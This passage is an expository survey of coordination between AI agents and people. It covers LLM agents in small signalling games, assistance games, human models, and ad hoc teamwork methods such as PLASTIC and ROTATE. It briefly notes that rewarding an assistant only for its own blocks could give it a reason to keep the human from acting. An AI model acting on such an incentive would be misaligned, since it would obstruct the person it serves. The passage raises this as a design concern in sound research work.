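Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to the randomness of agents early in training. A partner that starts out nearly random and gradually becomes more purposeful exposes the agent one level above it to a wider range of situations, and its actions are harder to read as a code. To check the second effect, they trained a model to guess hidden cards from a level-1 agent's actions. The model guessed less accurately when the actions came from many stages of training than when they came only from the finished agent. The agent one level above therefore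 has to rely more on grounded information, which is roughly what off-belief learning achieves by design.

They also trained a final agent as a best response to the whole chain, with most of the weight on the top two levels. They describe its score of 16.59 with Clone Bot as the best result so far. It beats the 16.00 they list for off-belief learning's level-4 agents, but not the 16.76 that Hu and colleagues had reported for those agents.

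### Language models in nine small games

All these agents learned from millions of moves in a game without meaningful labels. A language model can play from a written description that includes the labels, and it can reason about its partner in words. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is enough to coordinate without an agreement in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Their *text agents* read the description and choose one action at a time, while their *code agents* write a Python program for both players before the game starts. The researchers told both kinds that their partners would be independent agents and asked them to aim for high cross-play scores.

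Five of the nine games are about signals. One is Cat and Dog. Another, Ad-Hoc Conventions, replaces the animals with coloured levers and lasts ten rounds, so players can build a code as they go. In a harder variant, Alice presses buttons without knowing which signal each one shows Bob. The other two are versions of Tiny Hanabi, in which the first player's choice of A, B or C affects the score and can also signal that player's card to the second player.

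In Narrow Tunnel and Brittle Bridge, two players have to take turns at a bottleneck. Hayler and colleagues compare Narrow Tunnel to a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other. In the Matrix Game and Permuted Levers, both players must pick matching options at the same time.

The table gives the share of games that ended in failure, meaning a reward at or below that game's threshold, such as 0 in Cat and Dog. Each text agent played with a second copy of the same model. The code agents' figures are averages over programs from five models.

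| Game | Text: Grok 4.1 Fast | Text: GPT-5.2 | Code: own partner | Code: another model's partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 9% | 0% | 51% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% | 16% | 0% | 39% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, harder variant | 8% | 14% | 9% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 10% | 1% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric version | 21% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 10% | 24% | 18% |
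| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 2% | 7% | 17% |
| Matrix Game | 34% | 22% | 0% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers | 2% | 2% | 38% | 12% |

Hayler and colleagues want failure rates near zero in games this simple, but both text agents missed that standard in seven of the nine. In Cat and Dog, the code agents' programs averaged 9.75 with their own partners, 2.41 with another program from the same model, and −0.51 with a program from a different model. In Brittle Bridge and Permuted Levers, the programs failed more often with their own partners than with others, which suggests that many were bad programs and that not every failure came from clashing conventions.

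### Two "natural" codes

In one Cat and Dog game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted in its written reasoning that nothing in the game favoured either light code and that removing the wall was safe. It then chose the light because "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 called "on means dog" the natural convention in its reasoning, never considered bailing out, and guessed wrong.

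Hayler and colleagues asked each model 100 times what it would do in the same situation. Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code, so it did well with copies of itself. Most of the other models were not consistent. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. When the researchers told the models that their partner was an identical copy, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 percent of the time to about 5 percent, but as Alice it now turned on the light for both animals. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the game into German, also changed what the models did, although the payoffs stayed the same.

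The code agents mostly relied on order. Many paired the animals and light settings in order, but some put "on" first, while others put "off" first by treating it as 0 and "on" as 1. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast matched signals to levers in the order the instructions listed them, while Gemini 3 Pro matched them alphabetically, which gives the opposite code. DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the first lever, then used one signal for "same as last time" and the other for "changed". Each program made sense with its own partner.

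More capable models did not reliably coordinate better. Qwen3-14B nearly always found the safe solution to Cat and Dog, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11 percent of trials, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

More reasoning also had mixed effects. When GPT-5 mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its average reward in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 to 0.86, and its reasoning more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower at higher effort, but the differences were within the noise. High effort helped Claude Opus 5, which removed the wall in 74 percent of trials, up from 0 percent.

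### When shared wording helps

The symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi has a safe option worth 8 and two equally good codes worth 10. Methods that ignore labels get only 8. The code agents averaged 9.53 even with programs from other models, because the order of letters and numbers served as a focal point, and nearly all of them paired A with card 1 and C with card 2.

The same habit lowered scores in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the only code worth 10 pairs A with card 2 and C with card 1. Some programs used that code and others used the alphabetical one, and the average score with other models' programs was 6.48. Hayler and colleagues built another game to isolate this conflict, in which one lever pays 1.01 and another pays slightly less but has a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff.

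Text agents did best in Hint-Guess, a game in which one player shows a card from their hand to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. If no card matches the target exactly, the hinter has to rely on resemblance or on the partner ruling out the alternatives. In the three easier situations, four models paired with one another always gave the hint that people tend to give. In the hardest situation, they did so in 94 percent of trials. Code agents did poorly, falling back on the order or position of the cards.

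### A shared definition and its price

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short text, a *coordination-friendly definition*, which rules out any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. An agent can test for such a convention by asking whether a different but equivalent code could replace this one and, if the players are interchangeable, whether they could swap roles. The definition isn't specific to any game or code, so independent developers could agree on it in advance, much as the designers in the previous section agreed on a learning rule.

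In Cat and Dog, the definition worked completely for text agents. Four models from different companies played in every combination, five games each, and scored exactly 5 in every game. Worked examples of good coordination in other games were much less reliable. The definition lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It did little for code agents outside Cat and Dog and the game with the red arrow, and it did not help text agents in a small version of Hanabi.

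The drawback is clearest in Ad-Hoc Conventions. Revealing the lever every round earns 50 over ten rounds. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both averaged exactly 50. They no longer failed, but they also stopped building codes, even though a code could have been safe after the first round. Alice could signal once while Bob bailed out for 0.5. Both would then learn which lever had been correct, and they could keep the signal's meaning for the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5.

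Hayler and colleagues call this *under-coordination* and call reliance on brittle, arbitrary codes *over-coordination*. They consider under-coordination the less serious problem because it avoids catastrophic failures. However, even counting those failures, the text agents earned a higher average reward without the definition. With the definition, agents also lost useful shared wording in the symmetric Tiny Hanabi, where the code agents' average with other models fell from 9.53 to 7.10. In Brittle Bridge, the definition raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14 to 30 percent because each player waited for the other to step onto the bridge. Off-belief learning has a similar weakness, since an agent that treats every past action as random also ignores a code that the players have just built.

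The researchers also had a language model evolve a definition by proposing changes and keeping those that improved cross-play. The evolved definition was about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one. Under it, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's results as a text agent more than the handwritten version did, but only modestly improved how well code agents from different models played together.

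### What carries over to a person

All of these experiments tested AI agents with other AI agents. Clone Bot imitates people's past moves, but it can't show how a person would react to an unfamiliar partner. Two copies of Clone Bot average 21.01 in Hanabi, about four points more than any of the agents above earned with it, so agents could still gain a good deal from knowing how people play. The language-model results don't show that people would disagree about the light, either. People may share an association that the models lack, or the reverse.

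The experiments show that an agent's confidence in a code is poor evidence that its partner uses the same one. They also show that some actions require very little of a partner. If a robot plays Alice and removes the wall, a human Bob only has to look at the animal and name it, which he can do without a theory of how the robot reasons.

In an assistance game, however, the human has the private information and the robot has to interpret her actions. If she turns on the light, a robot using level-1 off-belief learning bails out and the pair earns 0.5. If the robot would read her light correctly with probability q, guessing would earn 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 on average, which is more than 0.5 when q exceeds 0.525. Even a slight tendency shared among people would therefore make guessing worthwhile. A random base policy assumes there is no such tendency, but the update works just as well with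 a base policy that describes what people actually do. If 87 percent of people press the button that matches the fruit they want, the robot's belief that she wants the strawberry rises to 0.87 after a red press, and it brings the strawberry instead of the tray.

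## Does planning against a model of the human remove the problem?

A base policy that describes what people actually do is a human model. A designer who has one can do without the coordinator. The designer holds the model π̂_H fixed and computes the robot's best response to it:

max over π_R of J(π̂_H, π_R)

The human is then part of the robot's environment, like the cook who chooses ingredients without regard to the robot. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding this best response is equivalent to solving an ordinary POMDP, which they call an *assistance POMDP*. Each human action changes the robot's belief:

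b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π̂_H(a_H | s, θ)

In the coordinator's update, the last factor is always 1 or 0. Here it is a prediction about a person, and data can show that it is wrong.

The idea of planning against a model of the human is older than the assistance game. Fern and colleagues (2014) treat the human as part of an environment in which only her goal is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite this work but make her a second player, because they considered that crucial to modelling her incentive to teach the robot.

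### A convention inside the model

In the two-signal game, let m be the probability, according to the model, that the human follows the red-for-A convention. After a red press, the robot's belief that she wants A is m, so the tray is best if m is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| m | Robot's best response | Reward the model predicts | Reward if she uses red-for-A | Reward if she uses red-for-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
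| 1 | A on red, B on blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.87 | A on red, B on blue | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Tray | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | B on red, A on blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Except at the two thresholds, the robot has exactly one best response, which depends on m, so a designer who sets m does not have to choose among equilibria separately. A robot whose model contains the wrong convention earns 0, just as it does when the coordinator's prescription is wrong, and it is equally certain of the wrong item. But a designer can learn m by watching people press buttons, which is an advantage over a prescription.

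Under a model that mixes the two conventions, the best plan is to bring the tray unless more than 60 percent of people use the same convention. For a single press, it makes no difference whether 59 percent of people always use red-for-A or each person uses it 59 percent of the time. It does matter when the human presses several times for the same item before the robot delivers. If each person is consistent, the later presses add no information, so the robot should stay 59 percent sure of A and bring the tray. A model whose only inputs are the state and the goal can't represent this consistency, because it has to treat every press as an independent draw. After five red presses, a robot using that model would be 86 percent sure of A.

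### People have reasons to depart from the model

An accurate model of the human can become inaccurate once the robot acts on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually assuming that she is simply pursuing that reward well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot using IRL plays a best response to a human who acts as if no robot were there. They also prove that in some games, the human's best response to that robot is to act differently. In the office-supplies example, she gives up a little reward to teach the robot more.

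Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated navigation task, in which the human steers the robot through a grid and the robot must then find rewarding places on its own. Across 500 random reward functions, a demonstrator who took the robot's inference into account did better on every measure than one who went straight for the highest reward. The instructive demonstrator visited several good areas, so the robot learned about all of them. They expect experienced users to switch to instructive demonstrations too, which would make the robot's model of them false.

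The robot's assumption about how rational the human was also mattered. If the robot expected nearly random behaviour, it learned nothing from her path. If it expected perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same path, so she couldn't show the robot which was hers. The instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality.

### Modelling the human as a teacher

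*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* then added teaching to the model. It describes an equilibrium between a pedagogic human, who chooses actions that help the robot infer her goal, and a pragmatic robot, which interprets her actions on the assumption that she is teaching. The paper notes that this equilibrium may not be unique, since there can be two human actions with two corresponding interpretations. The two-signal game, for example, has two conventions, so a robot that knows the human is teaching still doesn't know what red means.

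The robot also has to be right that the human is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to expect teaching from someone who isn't teaching or to overlook it in someone who is. In their example, a robot has to learn from a demonstration whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a *literal* human walks on the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a *pedagogic* human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Both keep to the pavement if grass is forbidden. If the two possibilities are equally likely at first and the robot sees the human on the pavement, a literal robot, which expects a literal human, assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed, while a pedagogic robot, which expects a pedagogic human, concludes that grass is forbidden.

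For any game with a shared payoff, they define a chain of policies. H₀ is the literal human, R₀ is the robot's best response to her, H₁ is a human who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the best response to H₁. Then

J(H₁, R₁) ≥ J(H₁, R₀) ≥ J(H₀, R₀) ≥ J(H₀, R₁).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is a best response to its own human, and the middle one holds by the definition of H₁. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

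The theorem compares only policies from a single chain, so it doesn't cover two teachers with different codes. In the two-signal game, the buttons themselves are worth nothing, so a literal human presses at random and the literal robot brings the tray. With that robot, no human policy does better than any other, so any code qualifies as H₁. If H₁ is the red-for-A convention, the four values are 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. But another teacher could just as well choose red-for-B, and with her the pedagogic robot earns 0 while the literal robot still earns 0.6. If 65 percent of people pressed the matching colour even when they weren't teaching, the literal robot would follow the colours, a teacher's best response would be to match every time, and only one code would remain. The convention therefore depends on the policy at the bottom of the chain, as in level-k reasoning.

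Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on recorded behaviour from 60 people moving through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group scored only for their own moves, while the other also earned a bonus for what another person would learn from watching them. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. Unexpectedly, the literal robot also guessed the reward function slightly more often than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, but the difference was not significant. The pedagogic robot used a leading cognitive science model of teaching, with parameters fitted to the same data.

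Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach. According to their theory, this variation hurts a pedagogic robot more than a literal one. Having the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was did not help. They also found that a robot can infer people's goals less accurately when it uses a model that predicts their actions better. Choosing a human model by its predictive accuracy is therefore risky, since a model can become more accurate by predicting habits that have nothing to do with the goal.

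### Action values that depend on the robot's plan

The extension of the planning method by Malik and colleagues to humans who err was another early attempt at a more realistic model. It requires only that the human choose among her actions according to their values. The value Q_H(s, a_H, σ) is the reward she can expect after taking action a_H in state s, where σ is the robot's plan, including how it will respond to each thing she might do. A common choice makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

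π_H(a_H) ∝ exp(β · Q_H(s, a_H, σ))

A higher β means fewer mistakes.

These values depend on how the robot will interpret her. In the two-signal game, suppose the robot's plan σ is to bring A if she presses red and B if she presses blue, and she wants A. Red is then worth 1 to her and blue 0, so with β = 2 she presses red 88 percent of the time. If the plan is reversed, she presses blue 88 percent of the time. The extension no longer assumes that she is perfectly rational, but it still assumes that she knows whichever plan the planner is considering. Both plans are therefore worth 0.88, and the tie remains.

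In a two-recipe version of the cooking task, the robot starts by preparing meat. Such a human then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, as long as it expects anyone who wants soup to prepare tomatoes. In simulation, the team using this solution always prepared the right recipe, whereas a team whose human chose ingredients as if she were alone failed up to half the time.

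Malik and colleagues also paired robots with simulated humans who didn't match the robots' models of them, in a version with four recipes. Humans who taught got the right recipe more than 90 percent of the time on average, even if they made random mistakes. Humans who didn't teach succeeded about 70 percent of the time if they were otherwise rational and about 40 percent if they made mistakes. The robot's model mattered much less, with average success rates between 66 and 77 percent across the models. These tests varied how rational the human was and whether she taught, but not the code she used.

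In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with a robot that expected teaching and with one that didn't. The robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but the one that expected teaching did significantly better with five, and ten people preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot was the "student" and which was the "observer", so the participants had received part of the briefing that the theory assumes. Many said afterwards that they behaved much the same with both robots, and one had tried to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with both.

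### A building game with 10^400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the fixed-model approach to a much larger problem. Their Minecraft game uses a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. The human sees the house she wants as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what she does. A correct change to a block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, whoever makes it. The houses come from a collection that people built in an earlier study, and the researchers held some out for testing.

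The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers changed its rewards and gave it extra training signals, it built only 7 percent of the house. One change was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. They point out that this no longer solves the assistance game and could give an assistant a reason to keep the human from acting.

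AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result of each move to be known, but the assistant knows neither the human's next action nor the reward. The AssistanceZero network uses the history so far to predict four things: which actions look promising for the assistant, how much reward is still to come, which block belongs at each location, and what the human will do next. The search tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the predictions, estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals, and continues from there. With a simulated human that imitated people, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's block changes from 200 to 158.

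### Choosing the human model

An assistant that does well with one simulated human may do badly with people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build houses for reward alone, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero. Three used *behaviour cloning*, which learns to imitate recorded actions. The recordings came from 18 sessions with five people, who built alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the rest. The last three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those to which a cloned model assigns high probability. The table shows both reward-only models and the best model from each of the other two groups. Prediction error measures how poorly a model predicts what people do.

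| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with helper | House built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| People | – | – | 80% |

The reward-based models build too fast and predict people badly, while the cloned model predicts them best but builds too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate. An assistant was also trained with each model and tested with all the other models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-based ones produced the worst. This is a better test than prediction error alone, given what Milli and Dragan found, but all the partners were simulated.

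With the chosen piKL model, the final assistant built 26 percent of the house and reduced the simulated human's block changes from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated the experienced helper built 3 percent and saved the human about four changes.

Sixteen people then built the same house several times: alone, with each of these two assistants, and with a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint. They didn't know which helper they had. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as removing the other extra blocks after it had built the walls too high and someone broke one of them.

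These results show that a best response to a fairly rough human model can help real people. But this task is easier for such a model, because most of what a person does to build her house also shows what the house looks like. The assistant can learn from a correctly placed block without a shared code, which it would need to interpret a red button.

### What the model leaves out

Laidlaw and colleagues formally define the human's policy as depending only on the state and her goal, π_H(a_H | s, θ). They acknowledge that a human policy could also depend on the history, but justify the simplification by citing the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy needs only these two inputs. However, the corollary in that paper includes a third input, the robot's belief.

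The omission can matter. Suppose there are four items, the human makes two presses, each on one of two buttons, and the team earns 1 only if the robot then picks the right item. An optimal pair always succeeds, because the first press can narrow the four items to two and the second can identify the right one. But if the world state doesn't record the first press or count the presses, a human who looks only at the state and her goal follows the same rule both times. If that rule assigns each item a fixed button, she presses the same button twice, so the robot can distinguish only two groups of items and is right half the time. If she may choose buttons at random, the team succeeds at most 62.5 percent of the time. The corollary avoids this problem because it lets her second press depend on the robot's belief, which changes after the first press. A press counter would also solve it, though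 in games with chance events the belief can matter even with a counter.

A simplified policy can represent a person who breaks a misplaced block, since the mistake is visible in the world. It can't represent someone who stops giving hints once she thinks the robot has understood, unless that understanding shows in what the robot has built. It also can't represent someone who keeps to a personal code that differs from her neighbour's.

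In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues do use cloned models that take the history into account. They found that a recurrent network predicted people better than a network without memory, and they note that a recurrent network can also represent a mixture of different people. The piKL models build on these networks, but their search assumes that the other player does nothing, so it doesn't account for how the assistant will interpret the simulated human's actions. Any communication by the simulated human has to come from the recordings, in which the only partner was a human player.

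## Can the robot learn the human's convention during the task?

A robot can learn a person's code by working with her. If she presses red, gets a strawberry and sends it back, the robot has evidence about her that a model of the average person doesn't contain. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, defined the general problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, which is to build an agent that can work well with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything first. They compare it to joining a pick-up game of soccer in a foreign country, where the newcomer can't speak to the other players but can watch them and find a useful position.

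In zero-shot coordination, the partner was trained with the same learning rule as the agent, and the agent has no time to adapt. In ad hoc teamwork, the agent can change its behaviour as it plays, and the partner can be an old program, another company's robot or a person. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) instead treats zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have the same reward.

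Stone and colleagues require teammates to be competent, which means each can reach some minimum score in at least one team. If the minimum in the two-signal game is 0.8, a human who uses the red-for-B convention is competent because she scores 1 with the right robot, but a human who presses at random is not, because no robot can score more than 0.6 with her. Stone and colleagues say that if a teammate's strategy is fixed, the agent should learn it and play a best response. They warn that even simple games become complicated when the teammate is learning too.

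### A list of possible partners

The most common approach is the *type-based method*, in which each type is a complete policy that the partner might be following.

1. The designer lists the candidate types and gives each a prior probability. The types can come from an expert, from recordings, or from agents trained on the task.
2. After each action by the partner, the robot multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that this type would have taken that action. It then rescales the results.
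3. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the types according to their current probabilities.

If c is a type, π_c its policy and h_t the history up to time t, repeating step 2 gives

Pr(c | h_t) ∝ P(c) · Π_{τ<t} π_c(a_τ | h_τ)

where P(c) is the prior and Π multiplies the probabilities of all the actions so far. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's version, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, appears in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015). It takes the idea of types from Harsanyi's theory of games with incomplete information and adds Bellman's equation for planning ahead.

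In an assistance game, the robot doesn't know what the human wants either, so it needs a joint belief about her goal and her type:

b′(θ, c) ∝ b(θ, c) · π_c(a_H | h, θ)

Suppose the types in the two-signal game are the two conventions, and the robot considers them equally likely. If the human presses red, the robot learns that she either wants A and uses red-for-A or wants B and uses red-for-B, but the press gives it no evidence about which.

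If she wanted one item more often than the other, the robot could infer her code from her presses without ever seeing a reward. Suppose she wants A 70 percent of the time, and the robot knows this. After seven red presses and three blue ones, it would be about 97 percent sure that red means A. Codebreakers use the same principle when they match the most common symbol in a message to the most common letter. If she wants both items equally often, the robot needs other evidence, such as her reaction to a delivery.

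### When a guess is worth making

Suppose the two-signal game lasts T rounds. In each round, the human wants A or B with equal probability, independently of the earlier rounds, and she keeps the same convention throughout. The robot also sees the reward after each delivery, whereas in the standard assistance game it sees only her actions and the state of the world.

Suppose the robot guesses in the first round. It earns 0.5 on average, and the reward reveals the convention whether the guess was right or wrong. It then earns 1 in each of the other T − 1 rounds, for an expected total of

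0.5 + (T − 1) = T − 0.5.

Always bringing the tray earns 0.6T, while guessing earns T − 0.5. Guessing earns more when T > 1.25, so it is better whenever there are at least two rounds. It earns 0.1 less than the tray in the first round and 0.4 more in each later round. If the robot is going to guess, it should do so immediately, because each round of delay loses 0.4.

The tray earns 0.6 under either convention, so the robot can't learn from that reward which convention the human follows. A robot that considers only the current round will therefore bring the tray every time. To recognize the benefit of guessing, the robot has to plan at least two rounds ahead and account for what it will have learned by the second.

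The result holds even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If she presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time, one guess leaves the robot 90 percent sure of her convention. It then picks the right item in the second round with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. The average total over the two rounds is 1.32, still more than the 1.2 from two trays.

If a wrong item loses k points instead of earning 0, guessing first needs more rounds to beat the tray. Its expected total over T rounds is T − (1 + k)/2, which is higher than the tray's when T is greater than 1.25(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, the two strategies tie at five rounds. With a penalty of 9, guessing first is better only if the task lasts at least 13 rounds.

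If a wrong guess ends the collaboration, more rounds don't help. The robot earns T if it guesses right and 0 if it guesses wrong. With even odds, it averages 0.5T, which is less than the 0.6T it would earn by not guessing, for every T. It should guess only if it is already more than 60 percent sure of the convention, the same threshold as in the one-round game.

| Rounds | Always the tray | Guess first, wrong item earns 0 | Guess first, wrong item loses 3 | Guess first, wrong item ends the game |
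|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.5 | 8 | 5 |

A designer may be able to let the robot learn the human's convention without risking a mistake. If the robot can see which item she takes from the tray, it learns her convention after one round. Starting with the tray then earns 0.6 + (T − 1) = T − 0.4, which is better than guessing even when mistakes carry no penalty. A practice round with a harmless item would also reveal her convention. Both methods depend on her behavior in the safe round being a good predictor of her later behavior.

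### Reusing experience with earlier partners

A designer can list every convention when there are only two buttons, but in larger tasks the list has to come from another source. *Making Friends on the Fly* (Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2017) builds it from experience with earlier teammates, using an algorithm called PLASTIC that has two versions. PLASTIC-Model learns a model of how each past teammate behaves, works out which models fit the current teammate, and uses them to plan. PLASTIC-Policy learns a policy for cooperating with each past team and chooses among these policies as it plays.

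According to Mirsky and colleagues, PLASTIC-Policy searches its records of each past team for the situation most like the current one, then compares what happened next with what has just happened. The closer the match, the higher the probability it assigns to that team. This method doesn't require predicting individual actions, so it is useful in tasks like soccer, where positions vary continuously and planning through every possible action is difficult.

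Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit task and seven in simulated robot soccer. Independent developers wrote the teammates, which were not required to resemble one another. PLASTIC relies on new teammates behaving somewhat like old ones, and in these tests they were similar enough for it to adapt quickly. However, the developers were solving the same task, and a good way to chase prey or pass a ball may be similar for everyone. Nothing about the two-signal game makes one person's signalling code resemble another's, so the robot would have to rely on shared habits such as matching colours.

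Learning the human's convention also depends on what the robot can observe. Many ad hoc agents need the full state of the environment or their teammates' actions, at least during training. *RecBayes* (2025) proposes a method that needs neither and is intended for large environments that the agent sees only in part.

### Training against the gaps

An agent that learns from a fixed set of teammates has no particular reason to handle conventions outside it. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, therefore generate new teammates throughout training, choosing those that the agent handles badly. They measure how badly by *cooperative regret*, the gap between what the best partner could earn with a teammate and what the agent earns:

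Regret(π_R, π_H) = max over π of J(π_H, π) − J(π_H, π_R)

Training alternates between two steps. The first creates a teammate that makes this gap large, and the second trains the agent with all the teammates created so far. A red-for-B human is an ideal training partner for a robot that knows only red-for-A, because the robot earns 0 when it could earn 1. The robot has much less room to improve with a human who presses at random.

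A teammate can also create regret in a useless way, by playing well with its own best partner and ruining the task for everyone else. Wang and colleagues' term for an incentive to do this is *sabotage*. They remove it by also rewarding the generated teammate for remaining competent in situations it reaches while playing with the agent, so that some partner could still do well from there. In a small test game, agents could match on either of two actions or choose a third that ended the game with a penalty. Teammates trained only to create regret over a whole game chose the game-ending action with near certainty in more than a third of the possible situations. With ROTATE's objective, the probability of choosing it was close to zero.

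Researchers tested ROTATE in five Overcooked kitchens and one other task. It earned the highest average score with unfamiliar teammates in every task except a kitchen where each player can work alone. When the researchers trained the agent without its earlier teammates, scores fell in every task except that kitchen, probably because the agent forgot conventions it had already learned. The unfamiliar teammates were programs, 9 to 13 per task, so the comparison provides little evidence about which conventions people use.

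Even a perfectly trained agent can't learn its partner's convention if the task ends too soon. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two players each fetch one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. No policy succeeds with both in a single round, so some regret is unavoidable. In the repeated two-signal game, a random first guess leaves an expected regret of 0.5 under either convention, however many rounds follow, while the regret from always bringing the tray grows by 0.4 per round.

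### A few observations before the start

The robot may be able to watch a group before joining it. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add a handful of such observations to self-play. Each simulated agent i tries to increase its reward and also the sum

λ · Σ_{(s, a) ∈ D_i} log π_i(a | s)

Here D_i is the set of situations and actions observed for that player's role, and λ sets how much the observations count. The sum is higher when the agent's policy makes the observed actions likely.

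A few examples can be enough because Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group is already playing some equilibrium, so the observations only have to show the robot which one, not how to do the whole task. In the two-signal game, if the record shows that one person who wanted A pressed red, the robot can rule out the red-for-B convention and work out its own half through self-play. If the record showed only the press and not what the person wanted, the robot couldn't rule out either convention.

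In their traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid, earning 1 for each goal they reach and losing 5 for hitting one another. In 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Two observations of each driver, 20 in total, were enough to steer self-play to the correct side. An agent trained only to imitate those 20 actions drove badly.

The second test is closer to an assistance game. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and can send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are 20 · 19 · 18 = 6,840 ways to give the landmarks different symbols. Imitation alone could train a speaker, who only needs to learn one symbol for each landmark. It failed badly for a listener, who also has to learn to move, but self-play with relatively few observations produced a good listener. A robot in an assistance game is usually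 in the listener's position.

Observations can also lead to a better equilibrium than self-play finds. In a grid version of the stag hunt, plants are worth 1 to whoever reaches them, and a stag is worth 5 to each player if both reach it together. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt the stag. Agents given a moderate number of observations of hunters often did, and they earned more than two agents trained together without observations.

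All the groups in these experiments were made up of trained agents, and the data covered every role. A family that has never had a robot can't provide examples of how its robot should behave, only examples of people asking one another for things, and those people may not use the same signals with a machine.

### Separating the task from the partner

A robot that has to relearn cooking for every new cook will adapt slowly. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divide the agent's network into a task module, which all partners share, and a small module for each partner. When the agent plays with partner i, it multiplies their outputs:

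π_i(a | s) ∝ g_task(a | s) · g_i(a | z)

The first factor is the task module's probability for each action in state s, and the second is the partner module's probability, based on a summary z from the task module. Training pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's policies for all its partners. This average concentrates on one action if only that action makes sense, but it is spread over several if good responses differ between partners, and then the partner module determines the choice.

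Suppose the robot could also bring a brick, which nobody ever wants. After a red press, the task module would assign high probability to A and B and almost none to the brick. With a new partner, the robot would only have to find out which of the two fruits red stands for. In a game with many useless actions, this greatly reduces the exploration needed.

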